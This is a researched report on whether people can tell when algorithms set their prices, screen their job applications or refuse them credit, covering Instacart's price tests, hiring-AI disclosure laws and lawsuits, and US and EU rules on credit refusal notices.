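The shoppers could hardly have discovered any of this alone. Instacart told retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and called the price changes negligible. Even two friends comparing prices would have missed some differences. At one store, every participant saw ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so some seemed to be getting a better discount.

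Instacart replied that it had assigned customers to prices at random, in short tests by ten retailers, without using personal or demographic data. It also said that most customers saw the standard price. That may be true, but the standard price is not necessarily low, and 62% of the Seattle shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers.

A shopper can't tell a randomised price test from a price based on personal data, but comparing prices across a group can help distinguish them. If software sets prices at random, richer and poorer shoppers should pay about the same on average, whereas they should pay different amounts if it uses income. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and, for some of the sessions, past use of Instacart, and found no meaningful differences. This is consistent with Instacart's account but doesn't prove it, because 193 people spread over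 five sessions are too few to reveal a small effect, and the software could have used information that the researchers didn't have, such as browsing history.

On 22 December 2025, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests and promised that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would see the same prices. Retailers and food brands can still test promotions and discounts on the platform, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart had told the researchers that brands using its advertising service may draw on behavioural data for their offers. A personal discount of 50 cents changes the bill just as a personal price would, so families who see the same prices may still pay different amounts.

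### Prices that do use personal data

There is better evidence that companies *can* set prices from personal data than about how often they do. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, ordered eight companies to explain their pricing services. It published preliminary findings in January 2025. According to Groundwork Collaborative's summary, firms that supply pricing tools to retailers could set different prices using detailed information about individuals. The Trump administration then shelved the investigation. People can learn from the findings that such systems exist (awareness at level one), but not whether a particular shop uses one.

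New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, enacted in May 2025, took effect on 10 November that year. It requires most businesses that use a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm to display this sentence near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025) lists exemptions for insurers, other regulated financial firms and some transport and delivery services that use location to price trips. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of $1,000 per violation. BCLP's *New York's sweeping algorithmic pricing reforms* notes that shoppers can't sue under it.

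The Act does not forbid personalised prices. It also doesn't cover prices that change with general demand or stock, as Duane Morris' *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026) explains. A truly random price test would presumably need no label, because it uses no personal data. If the Act had been in force in September 2025, Instacart's tests could therefore have run without a label, provided they worked as the company described.

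The label would help Ben by taking him straight to level three, knowing that an algorithm acted in his own case, without having to find Rosa. It would help him very little with level four, because it doesn't show which data the shop used or whether they raised or lowered his price. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part X")*, an unofficial copy of the bill that appears to be another version of the text, includes a duty to disclose the personal data used, which would have helped him more. The label also doesn't show what he would otherwise have paid, so he couldn't tell whether to shop elsewhere.

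A missing label is ambiguous too. It may mean that the seller is breaking the law, as ConsumerAffairs warns shoppers, or that the seller is exempt or used no personal data. A shopper who always suspects a violation will think some prices are personalised when they are not.

There seems to be no published study of whether shoppers notice the label or how they interpret it. Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* mentions that it has appeared in food delivery apps, but that doesn't show that anyone reads it. In January 2026, Letitia James, New York's attorney general, complained that Instacart had "buried" its pricing disclosures on a page that customers could reach only by clicking on fine print. Shoppers who do read the label could easily misunderstand it, for example by assuming that the algorithm raised their price when it had given them a discount.

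Legislators have since moved from disclosure towards bans. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would prohibit prices based on data traceable to a person or device. Godoy (2026), in *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*, reported that the bill still needed the governor's signature and that Maryland and Connecticut had already acted. The New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for its own ban on 12 November, a month after Seattle's became law, according to Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. Both New York measures allow loyalty programmes and discounts for groups such as teachers or students, so some prices will still depend on who is buying.

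Courts may block such bans. In September, a federal judge temporarily blocked part of a New York law on rent-setting software, reasoning that a price recommendation is commercial speech even when software generates it. In *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, Devlin (2026) thinks the same reasoning could threaten the One Fair Price Act, although the judge said her decision was a close call.

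Where a ban survives, shoppers should have less need to guess whether their data changed a price. To prove violations, inspectors will still need to compare matched buyers, as in the Instacart test, or get access to the seller's records, because a screenshot of one customer's basket won't be enough.

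## What job applicants know about automated screening and interview scoring

Job applicants can't compare outcomes with each other the way shoppers can sometimes compare prices. What they know depends mostly on the stage of hiring they have reached and what the employer tells them at that stage.

### What an applicant sees at each step

When job applicants upload a CV and fill in an online form, they may be able to tell from the web address which company supplies the form, but not what its software does with their answers.

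The next step is parsing, in which software picks job titles, dates and skills out of the CV and sorts them into database fields. Some forms fill in automatically from the uploaded file, so applicants can see and correct what the software extracted. With other forms, applicants can't see the mistakes. One respondent in Enhancv's *AI Hiring in 2026* (2026), a survey by a résumé company, had worked in an industry for over ten years, with matching job titles, but was told they had no experience in it. A parsing error could explain that, but the respondent had no way to check.

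The software then scores how well the CV matches the job. Eightfold, a California company whose software Microsoft and PayPal use, scores applicants from 0 to 5. The employer sees the score, but the applicant normally doesn't.

An employer's screening software may filter applications or rank them. A filter rejects everyone who scores below a set level or gives the wrong answer to a screening question, such as whether they have a driving licence. A ranking puts the applications in order without rejecting any, and a recruiter reads from the top until she has enough good candidates.

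Suppose the job seeker who ranked forty-first out of two hundred scored 3.4, and the recruiter read only the top forty applications. A filter set at 3.0 would have let her through regardless of who else applied. Under the ranking, nobody opened her application, but the recruiter would have read it if one of the people above her had applied elsewhere.

An applicant may get the same email whether software or a recruiter rejected her, although the timing can be a clue. Eleven people told Enhancv about rejections that arrived within seconds, which is too fast for a recruiter to have read the application. A slow rejection is harder to interpret, because a recruiter may have considered the application carefully or may have closed the vacancy and sent one message to everyone still on the list.

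Some employers then interview applicants without a human interviewer. In a recorded interview, the applicant answers set questions on camera. Software may score the recording or a recruiter may watch it, but the applicant sees the same screen either way. In an AI-led interview, the software asks the questions and responds to her answers, so she will probably notice it, but she may not know what it measures. Several people in the Enhancv survey recalled being told to look at the camera. Doing so might have been part of the scoring, or the instruction might just have been advice about filming.

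Finally, a recruiter or manager may review the remaining candidates. The applicant learns the outcome only if someone sends it. Even if she learns that a person made the final decision, she doesn't know whether that person read her CV before or after seeing the score, or how many candidates the software had already removed.

### How many people had heard of AI in hiring

*AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that in December 2022, 61% of Americans had heard nothing at all about employers using AI in hiring, and only 7% had heard a lot. The figures come from the same Pew survey as the six-question quiz on everyday AI.

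Half of people who had applied for a job in the previous 12 months had heard at least a little about automated hiring systems, compared with 39% of all adults. Applying for a job therefore seems to go with somewhat more awareness, although recent applicants probably also differ from other adults in age and education. The other half of recent applicants did not even know that such systems exist.

Two-thirds of adults (66%) said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Many of them would have struggled to act on that preference because they would first have needed to know which employers used AI. People who had heard a lot about AI in hiring were about twice as likely to favour its use in reviewing applications as people who had heard nothing (43% against 21%). In Norway, by contrast, people who claimed to know the most about algorithms had the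 least favourable view of them.

No later survey seems to repeat Pew's question. The 2026 figures describe job seekers' own experiences and come from companies that sell hiring or résumé services.

### What job seekers reported in 2026

Greenhouse, which sells hiring software and an AI interviewing product, surveyed 2,950 active job seekers in five countries. According to Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), 63% of the 1,200 American respondents had been interviewed by AI, up 13 percentage points from six months earlier. The share was 47% in the UK, according to HR Grapevine's *Half of UK jobseekers have faced an AI interview* (2026), and 36% in Ireland.

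In Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* (2026), 70% of Americans who had been evaluated by an AI said the employer had not clearly disclosed this before their most recent AI interview. About one in five found out only once the interview had started. In the European edition, 13% in the UK and 9% in Ireland had been clearly told.

These percentages leave out applicants who never found out that AI had interviewed them. An applicant who assumes that a recruiter watched her recorded answers will say that no AI has ever interviewed her, even if software scored the recording. Her answer makes AI interviews look rarer than they are and removes her from the group that Greenhouse asked about disclosure. Other applicants may make the opposite mistake and count a recording that only people watched as an AI interview.

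Many candidates also didn't learn the result. Of the Americans who completed an AI interview, 28% went on to the next round, 13% received a formal rejection, 38% never heard back, and 13% were still waiting. Candidates who hear nothing can't easily ask for a review, because they may not know a decision has been made.

Enhancv surveyed 1,066 American job seekers in April 2026 and asked whether the company they had applied to had explicitly disclosed that it used AI to evaluate their application. Only 9.7% said it had done so clearly and 5.6% said it had in the fine print, while 68.5% said no and 16.2% didn't know. Enhancv combines the last two groups and concludes that 84.7% of candidates are "operating in the dark". That goes too far, because some of those who answered "no" may have applied to employers that didn't use AI and so had nothing to disclose.

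Enhancv also argues that partial disclosure is worse than none. Of the applicants who learned about the AI from the fine print, 65% believed that hiring tools were biased against people like them, compared with 48% of those who received no disclosure. But the fine-print group had only about 60 people, and suspicious applicants may be more likely to read fine print.

Greenhouse and Enhancv both have a commercial interest in the subject. Greenhouse argues for AI interviews that employers explain properly, which it can help them provide, and Enhancv, a résumé company, gains customers when applicants worry about screening software. Enhancv reports a margin of error of three points, which would be right only for a random sample, but doesn't describe how it found its respondents. The surveys are decent evidence that employers often fail to tell candidates about AI, but weaker evidence of exactly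 how often.

### Rejections that applicants blame on AI

Many applicants believe that a machine turned them down. The career adviser Gorick Ng says in Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) that candidates now assume "every rejection is automated". Of the 538 people in Enhancv's data who had been rejected without any human feedback in the past year, 63.8% blamed an AI, 13.9% thought a person was responsible, and 22.3% said they had no way of knowing.

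Nobody seems to have published a count of how often software rejects applicants without anyone reading their applications. Surveys of employers usually ask whether they use AI at all. Enhancv cites an October 2024 survey by ResumeBuilder, in which 51% of 948 business leaders said their companies used AI in hiring. It also gives a figure of 82% for résumé screening. If that is a share of the companies using AI in hiring, about 42% of all the companies screened résumés with AI (0.51 × 0.82). This doesn't show how many of them let the software reject anyone, and a company may use it for only some vacancies.

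The true rate of rejection by software is unknown, so the survey figures give only the minimum number of applicants who were wrong under an assumed rate. About 343 of the 538 applicants blamed an AI. If software alone had rejected 40% of the 538, or 215 people, at least 128 of the 343 would have been wrong. If it had rejected 70%, all 343 could have been right. The survey therefore can't establish how many applicants wrongly blamed an AI. The 120 who said they couldn't know gave the answer that best fitted their evidence.

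Applicants who hear nothing back can't safely conclude that software rejected them, because overworked recruiters often don't reply either. Recruiters process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby reported by Axios. That volume gives employers a strong reason to automate, but even an employer that used no software would have to turn down some 290 people for each job and might write to few of them. Recruiters aren't sure what their systems do either, and only 21% said they were "very confident" that these systems weren't weeding out qualified candidates.

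Some applicants who blame an AI are partly right. If software ranked an applicant so low that the recruiter never reached her application, it largely determined the outcome, though it didn't reject her. If a simple rule rejected an applicant for lacking a driving licence, the decision was automatic, but many people wouldn't call the rule AI. Surveys that offer a choice between "AI" and "a person" can't distinguish these cases.

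Court cases may eventually provide better evidence. In *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected applicants accuse Workday, a large supplier of human resources software, of discrimination, alleging that its software screened out people applying to other companies (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The judge let most of the case proceed in June 2026 but has not decided whether the claim is true. A magistrate judge ruled in May that the plaintiffs can obtain factual data about the tools' performance, although some bias tests that Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction may stay confidential (Epstein Becker Green, *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, 2026). The data could show how many applications the software rejected before a recruiter saw them.

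### New York City's notice law

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to tell candidates about some hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit, and must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

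The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and genders. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains the required measure, the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. An applicant can use the ratio to learn how the tool treats groups, but not how it scored her. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

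For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count by another research team, which found only nineteen published audits linked to the law in its first six months.

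These low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer whose recruiters consult a ranking but also read many of the applications might decide it needs neither an audit nor a notice. As with New York's pricing label, an applicant can't tell from a missing notice whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

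The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. His audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's team found 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

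According to the Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), officials had particular trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, and this lack of disclosure often leaves applicants unaware of the screening. This weakens enforcement that relies on complaints, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about, so the employers that disclose nothing are the least likely to attract complaints.

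The city agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that since January the city has begun investigating on its own initiative and has issued its first real fines. But the article names no employer that paid one, and elsewhere it attributes a Colorado law's number to Connecticut, so the claim needs better confirmation.

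### Notice duties in Illinois, California and Colorado

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers across the state to tell applicants and employees when they use AI in decisions about hiring, discipline or dismissal, among other things. The state has not settled what the notice must contain. Epstein Becker Green describes draft rules from May that would have made employers name the product and its developer, explain its purpose and list the kinds of personal data it collects. The state withdrew the draft on 2 June and has not published another. An employer could therefore argue that a brief statement that it uses AI is enough. Such a statement would bring an applicant to level two, knowing that this employer uses such a system, but tell them little more.

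California has so far focused on discrimination. Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* (2026) explains that since October 2025 the state's anti-discrimination rules have expressly covered automated hiring tools, including those supplied by outside companies. Employers may need to keep records of how a tool influenced a decision, but applicants usually won't see them unless they bring a case. Separate privacy rules on automated decisions, which apply to hiring from 1 January 2027, will require covered businesses to notify people before using the technology.

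Colorado's requirements begin on the same day. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required notice whenever a high-risk system was used in a decision such as hiring, but that law never took effect. In May 2026, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which focuses on notice and disclosure and drops the earlier requirements for risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments. Colorado was still consulting on the detailed rules in October, and a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could extend to the new law.

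### The Eightfold lawsuit

Two California job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are using a much older law to try to get applicants more information. They sued Eightfold on 20 January 2026. In their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, they argue that the software's 0-to-5 scores are consumer reports, the legal category that includes credit reports and background checks. They do not accuse the software of bias.

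Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a consumer report includes information from a consumer reporting agency about someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" that is used to help decide whether the person gets credit, insurance or a job. If Eightfold's scores for job applicants fall under this definition, the company must make certain disclosures and let applicants review and correct what it reports about them.

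According to the complaint, Eightfold combines an application with data from other sources, including social media profiles, location data and online activity, and ranks applicants by their "likelihood of success". The complaint also alleges that employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates and often discard the others before anyone looks at their applications. If this is accurate, many applicants were screened out by a ranking from a company they may not have known existed.

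Eightfold rejects the claims. A spokesman told Kulp (2026), in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*, that the software uses data that candidates intentionally share or customers provide, and added, "We do not scrape social media and the like." The company doesn't dispute that it produces scores from 0 to 5. In court, it argues that it is a software company that neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

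The source of the data could decide the case. Under the Act, a reporting agency assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) suggests that an AI supplier may fall outside this definition. An employer that uses bought software to analyse its own applicants' CVs looks different from one that buys a file on a stranger. In 2024, the CFPB issued guidance that favoured the plaintiffs' reading, saying that a supplier could count as an agency if it built its scores with data from elsewhere, including its other customers. But the Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025, as FindLaw notes.

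Kistler told the *New York Times*, as quoted in National Law Review, that she deserved to know what was being collected about her and shared with employers, and that she couldn't address any problems without feedback. A victory could let applicants see and dispute this information, which would take them to the fourth and fifth levels of awareness. But Pauline Kim, a professor of employment law, told Kulp that the law would provide only limited transparency because it comes from an earlier era, and that this would probably be too little to ensure that the systems are fair.

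The case has moved to federal court, where Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. Eightfold filed its latest known brief on 9 July 2026. On 1 October, Mills still described the central question as open, and no ruling on the request appears to have been published since.

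## Credit decisions and what refusal notices tell people

Since the 1970s, people refused credit in the US have had a right to be told why, so credit is the best available test of whether requiring notices makes people aware of algorithmic decisions. The right comes from two laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and, since amendments in 1976, has required lenders to explain refusals under detailed rules called Regulation B. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers decisions that use a credit report, and two job seekers are now trying to apply it to hiring scores.

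Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) write in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that Congress had two aims in requiring lenders to explain refusals. It wanted to make lenders less likely to discriminate, and to let refused applicants know where they fell short so that they could improve their position or correct a mistake.

### What a US lender must send

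A lender must send the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, along with an adverse action notice if it refuses. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons for the notice, but its commentary advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. If a scoring system produced the refusal, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, and the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason.

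The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds further requirements when the decision rests even partly on a credit report. The lender must name the credit bureau that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it used and list up to four key factors that lowered the score (five if one of them is the number of recent credit checks). The applicant has 60 days to request a free copy of the report. The lender also tells her in the letter that the bureau did not make the decision. *Did you know what's an adverse action notice*, a guide from the credit-scoring company VantageScore, calls it a fairly common assumption that the bureau did.

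Where the lender got its information therefore affects what a refused borrower learns. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history, where the borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record.

A refusal letter can contain two lists, one with perhaps four reasons for the refusal and the other with up to five factors behind the credit score. The lists may differ if, for instance, high card balances lowered an applicant's score but the lender refused her because she had just changed jobs. The CFPB's commentary treats providing each list as a separate duty, but a reader could easily mistake the two for one list.

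Neither law requires the lender to state whether a model or a person made the decision, and the reasons given don't reveal it. The reasons can also be vaguer than Congress seems to have expected. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes a passage from the period on why consumers would benefit from learning that the problem was, for example, their "short residence in the area", but a notice doesn't have to include the word "short".

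### A worked example of reason codes

Lenders usually pick their reasons from a standard list of short phrases, known as reason codes. Suppose a lender uses a simple scorecard with three factors and a pass mark of 120 points. An applicant scores 97 and is 23 points short:

| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 60 | 25 |
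| Recent applications for credit | 32 | 40 | 8 |

If the lender ranks the factors by how many points she lost, the order is card balances, length of history, recent applications.

Both examples in the CFPB's commentary compare the applicant with an average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed, rather than with the maximum. Suppose people who only just passed averaged 45 points for card balances, 52 for history and 25 for recent applications. She is then 15 points below them on balances and 17 below on history, but 7 above them on recent applications. History moves to first place, and recent applications should not be listed at all. Under the commentary, a lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of the examples, so this lender could have trouble defending a list based on the maximum.

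Under either method, the notice takes her only part of the way up the five levels:

| Level | What she learns | What the notice can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems exist | Lenders use credit scores, if the notice discloses one | Any mention of scoring, if the lender used no credit report |
| 2. This lender uses one | The lender looked at her credit score, if it did | That it also has a scorecard of its own |
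| 3. It acted in my case | Any credit score disclosed played some part | Whether software or a loan officer refused her |
| 4. On what basis | The names of the main factors | Her points, the pass mark and what was wrong with each factor |
| 5. With what effect and what recourse | She was refused, and she can check her credit report for errors | What would have changed the result |

The gaps at levels four and five affect what she can do next. She could pass by raising her score for card balances from 30 to 53. Waiting before she applies for anything else could add at most 8 points, which wouldn't be enough. With only the names of the factors, she can't tell which of these remedies could work.

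### Models whose inputs interact

A scorecard adds up points, so an applicant's shortfall on one factor stays the same whatever happens to the others. In a more complex model, one factor's effect can depend on another, so there may be no single correct way to rank the reasons for a refusal.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposes comparing a refused applicant with an approved profile by switching her factors into it one at a time, in every possible order. Each factor's contribution is the average change it causes, and the notice names the factors with the largest contributions.

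Shanklin and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk (measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default), but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. If the method switches in the short history first, nothing happens until it adds the heavy credit use, which then gets all 4. In the opposite order, the short history gets all 4. Each therefore averages 2:

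| Factor | Contribution under the method | Fall in risk if she fixed only this |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit checks | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and credit checks, although fixing either of the other factors would help more. If the bureau had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to look for the mistake.

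Ranking factors by how much the applicant would gain from fixing each one doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would give both factors zero, and a notice based on it might name neither.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) tested explanation methods on consumer credit data and found that standard methods can highlight factors that people can't change, or whose change wouldn't alter the decision. A refusal notice that lists only such factors may be accurate, but it won't help applicants work out what to change to get approved.

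### Whether people understand the notices

There is little direct evidence on whether people read or understand refusal notices. The best test would be to ask refused applicants to explain their own letters and compare their answers with the lender's records. The available surveys are less direct.

CNNMoney (2014) reported on a VantageScore survey of lenders, almost half of whom said that unclear communication about refusals frustrated their customers. A third thought clearer and simpler language would help, and 38% favoured adding tips for improving a score. Only 10% translated the explanations into Spanish, so some applicants couldn't read the reasons. The reported frustration was the lenders' impression of their customers, and VantageScore announced at the same time that it had translated its own website of explanations into Spanish.

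The closest recent figure comes from a survey of 2,199 cardholders about credit card limits. PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don’t Understand Credit Limit Decisions* found that 63% did not clearly understand how these limits were decided. A third felt that at least one decision in the past three years had been unfair, as did nearly 60% of borrowers with poor credit. Respondents rated their own understanding, so the survey doesn't show how many could have named the right factors. The 63% also includes people who had received an increase or no decision at all, so it doesn't measure how well notices work.

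People's knowledge of credit scores themselves has been studied for longer. Consumer Federation of America's *Survey Shows Consumers Lack Essential Knowledge on Credit Reporting and Credit Scores* (2003) found that many Americans didn't understand basic facts about scores and admitted it. People with low and moderate incomes knew least, although they tend to pay the most for credit and have the most to lose from an inaccurate score. The survey shows that the subject was still unfamiliar to many people after nearly three decades of refusal notices. Free access to scores has since become much more common, so people may well know more now.

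Europeans seem no better informed about the use of algorithms in lending. Just over a third of the people Grzymek and Puntschuh surveyed in 2018 knew about it, and in a later British survey, 24% had heard of AI being used to judge loan risk. Most of these people had probably not been refused a loan recently. Refusal notices reach only people who have, so they could inform those people well and still barely change what the public knows.

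Some notices are also defective themselves. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Regulatory requirements related to adverse action notifications* (2025) describes problems that US bank examiners have found and their advice to lenders. The examiners suggested that lenders train underwriters to record their reasons, test automated disclosure systems after updates and have a second person review every notice. They also stressed that a lender must disclose a credit score that played any part in a refusal.

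### The circulars of 2022 and 2023

As lenders adopted machine learning, the CFPB issued two circulars explaining how it interprets the law. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders whose models were too complex for them to explain. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the circular told lenders not to use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. Telling an applicant that she had failed to reach a qualifying score was not enough. A summary by the law firm Cooley, *CFPB warns complex consumer credit decision models may violate ECOA* (2022), notes that the circular gave lenders no guidance on how to comply.

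The second, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with the checklist of common reasons on the regulator's sample forms. Some models use data that applicants wouldn't expect, and no item on the checklist may match. The circular gave two examples:

- If a model refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.
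- If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably not do either. The lender would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or goods.

The second example has a precedent in a 2008 case, in which the Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of limiting customers' credit lines because they had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

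CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among dozens of documents that the regulator withdrew on 12 May 2025. But the circulars had only interpreted existing duties, which remain in force. Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and its commentary still requires those reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered. The commentary on the sample forms also bars lenders from ticking the closest item when it isn't the real reason. Applicants have mainly lost the regulator's worked examples and its public warning that complexity doesn't excuse lenders from these duties.

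The CFPB has since changed Regulation B itself. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule, in force since 21 July 2026, that removed the "effects test", which could make a lending practice unlawful because of its unequal results even if nobody intended them. The rule did not change the notice requirements. Notices may now matter more for detecting discrimination, because someone who suspects it has to show that the lender treated her differently, and the stated reasons are among the few pieces of evidence she receives.

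NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Better Markets has criticized a new AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group says the framework fails to address the fair-lending risks that arise when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

Colorado will soon require more than federal law does. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there will have to disclose clearly that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show a refused applicant all the data the AI used and let her correct errors. The state has now adopted its detailed rules, which also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).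 The disclosure would help with level three, where the federal notice is weakest. Seeing all the data would help an applicant find mistakes, but she still wouldn't know which mistake led to the refusal unless she also knew how much weight each item carried.

### Two European rulings

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights when a decision with serious consequences rests solely on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether credit scoring counts as such a decision, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the ruling, producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other firm "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to give someone a contract. The Court thereby rejected the argument that credit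 agencies only supply a score and the lender makes the decision.

An agency in that position must therefore tell people that it makes automated decisions about them, and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. But the ruling did not specify how much detail "meaningful information" requires.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

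An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK should receive the formula, her value on each factor and even a list of other people's scores, so that she could check the firm's account. The Court of Justice instead held that a firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Providing a formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

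Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. For the applicant with 97 points, it would mean telling her how far her card balances would have to fall for her to get the loan, which is the most important information missing from the American notice.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a firm that makes this argument must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling also barred Austria's general rule of denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

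These rights are stronger on paper than the American ones, but people mostly have to invoke them themselves. CK had to ask for her explanation, complain to a regulator and go to court. She won a final decision in October 2019, but more than five years later the Court of Justice was still deciding what the firm had to tell her. American applicants get less information, but they normally get it within a month, without a lawsuit.

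### The case for short reasons

Lenders have good arguments for keeping explanations short. A refused applicant may stop reading a long letter, and both the CFPB's commentary and the Court of Justice favour brevity. Detailed reasons can also help people cheat. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of how language models explain refused requests, notes that giving every reason for denying someone access to a computer system can help an attacker probe its rules. A fraudster could similarly send a lender a series of applications, changing one detail each time. A lender that has spent heavily on its model also doesn't want to publish the weights for competitors to see.

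But leaving out reasons can also harm applicants. The same study warns that someone who is refused a public benefit for three reasons but told only one may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again. It recommends giving every reason, or at least stating that there are others. Reapplying for credit can also reduce the chance of approval, because a scorecard like the one above takes points off for recent applications.

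The lenders' arguments are better reasons for a short list than for vague items. "Card balances too high" is hardly longer than "card balances", and it gives a fraudster very little extra help.

### People who receive no notice

Lenders send refusal notices only to applicants they refuse. Someone who never applies because she expects a refusal gets no notice, even if she would have been approved. Someone who withdraws her application doesn't get one either.

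When someone asks about a loan before applying, the lender's response determines whether she gets a refusal notice. If the lender tells her which loans she could qualify for and how to apply, the CFPB's commentary lets it treat her request as an enquiry and send no notice. If it tells her that it wouldn't approve the mortgage she asked about, it has refused an application and must give her the reasons. A customer steered towards a smaller loan may therefore never learn that her record ruled out the larger one.

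Borrowers can also accept worse terms without realising it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025) explains that a lender that makes a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, has 90 days to send a notice *if the applicant does not accept*. An applicant who takes the smaller loan at least knows that she asked for more, but one who asks for a quote and receives a high interest rate has nothing to compare it with. Credit-reporting rules may entitle her to a notice that her credit report affected the price, but not to be told what rate a customer with a better score would have got.

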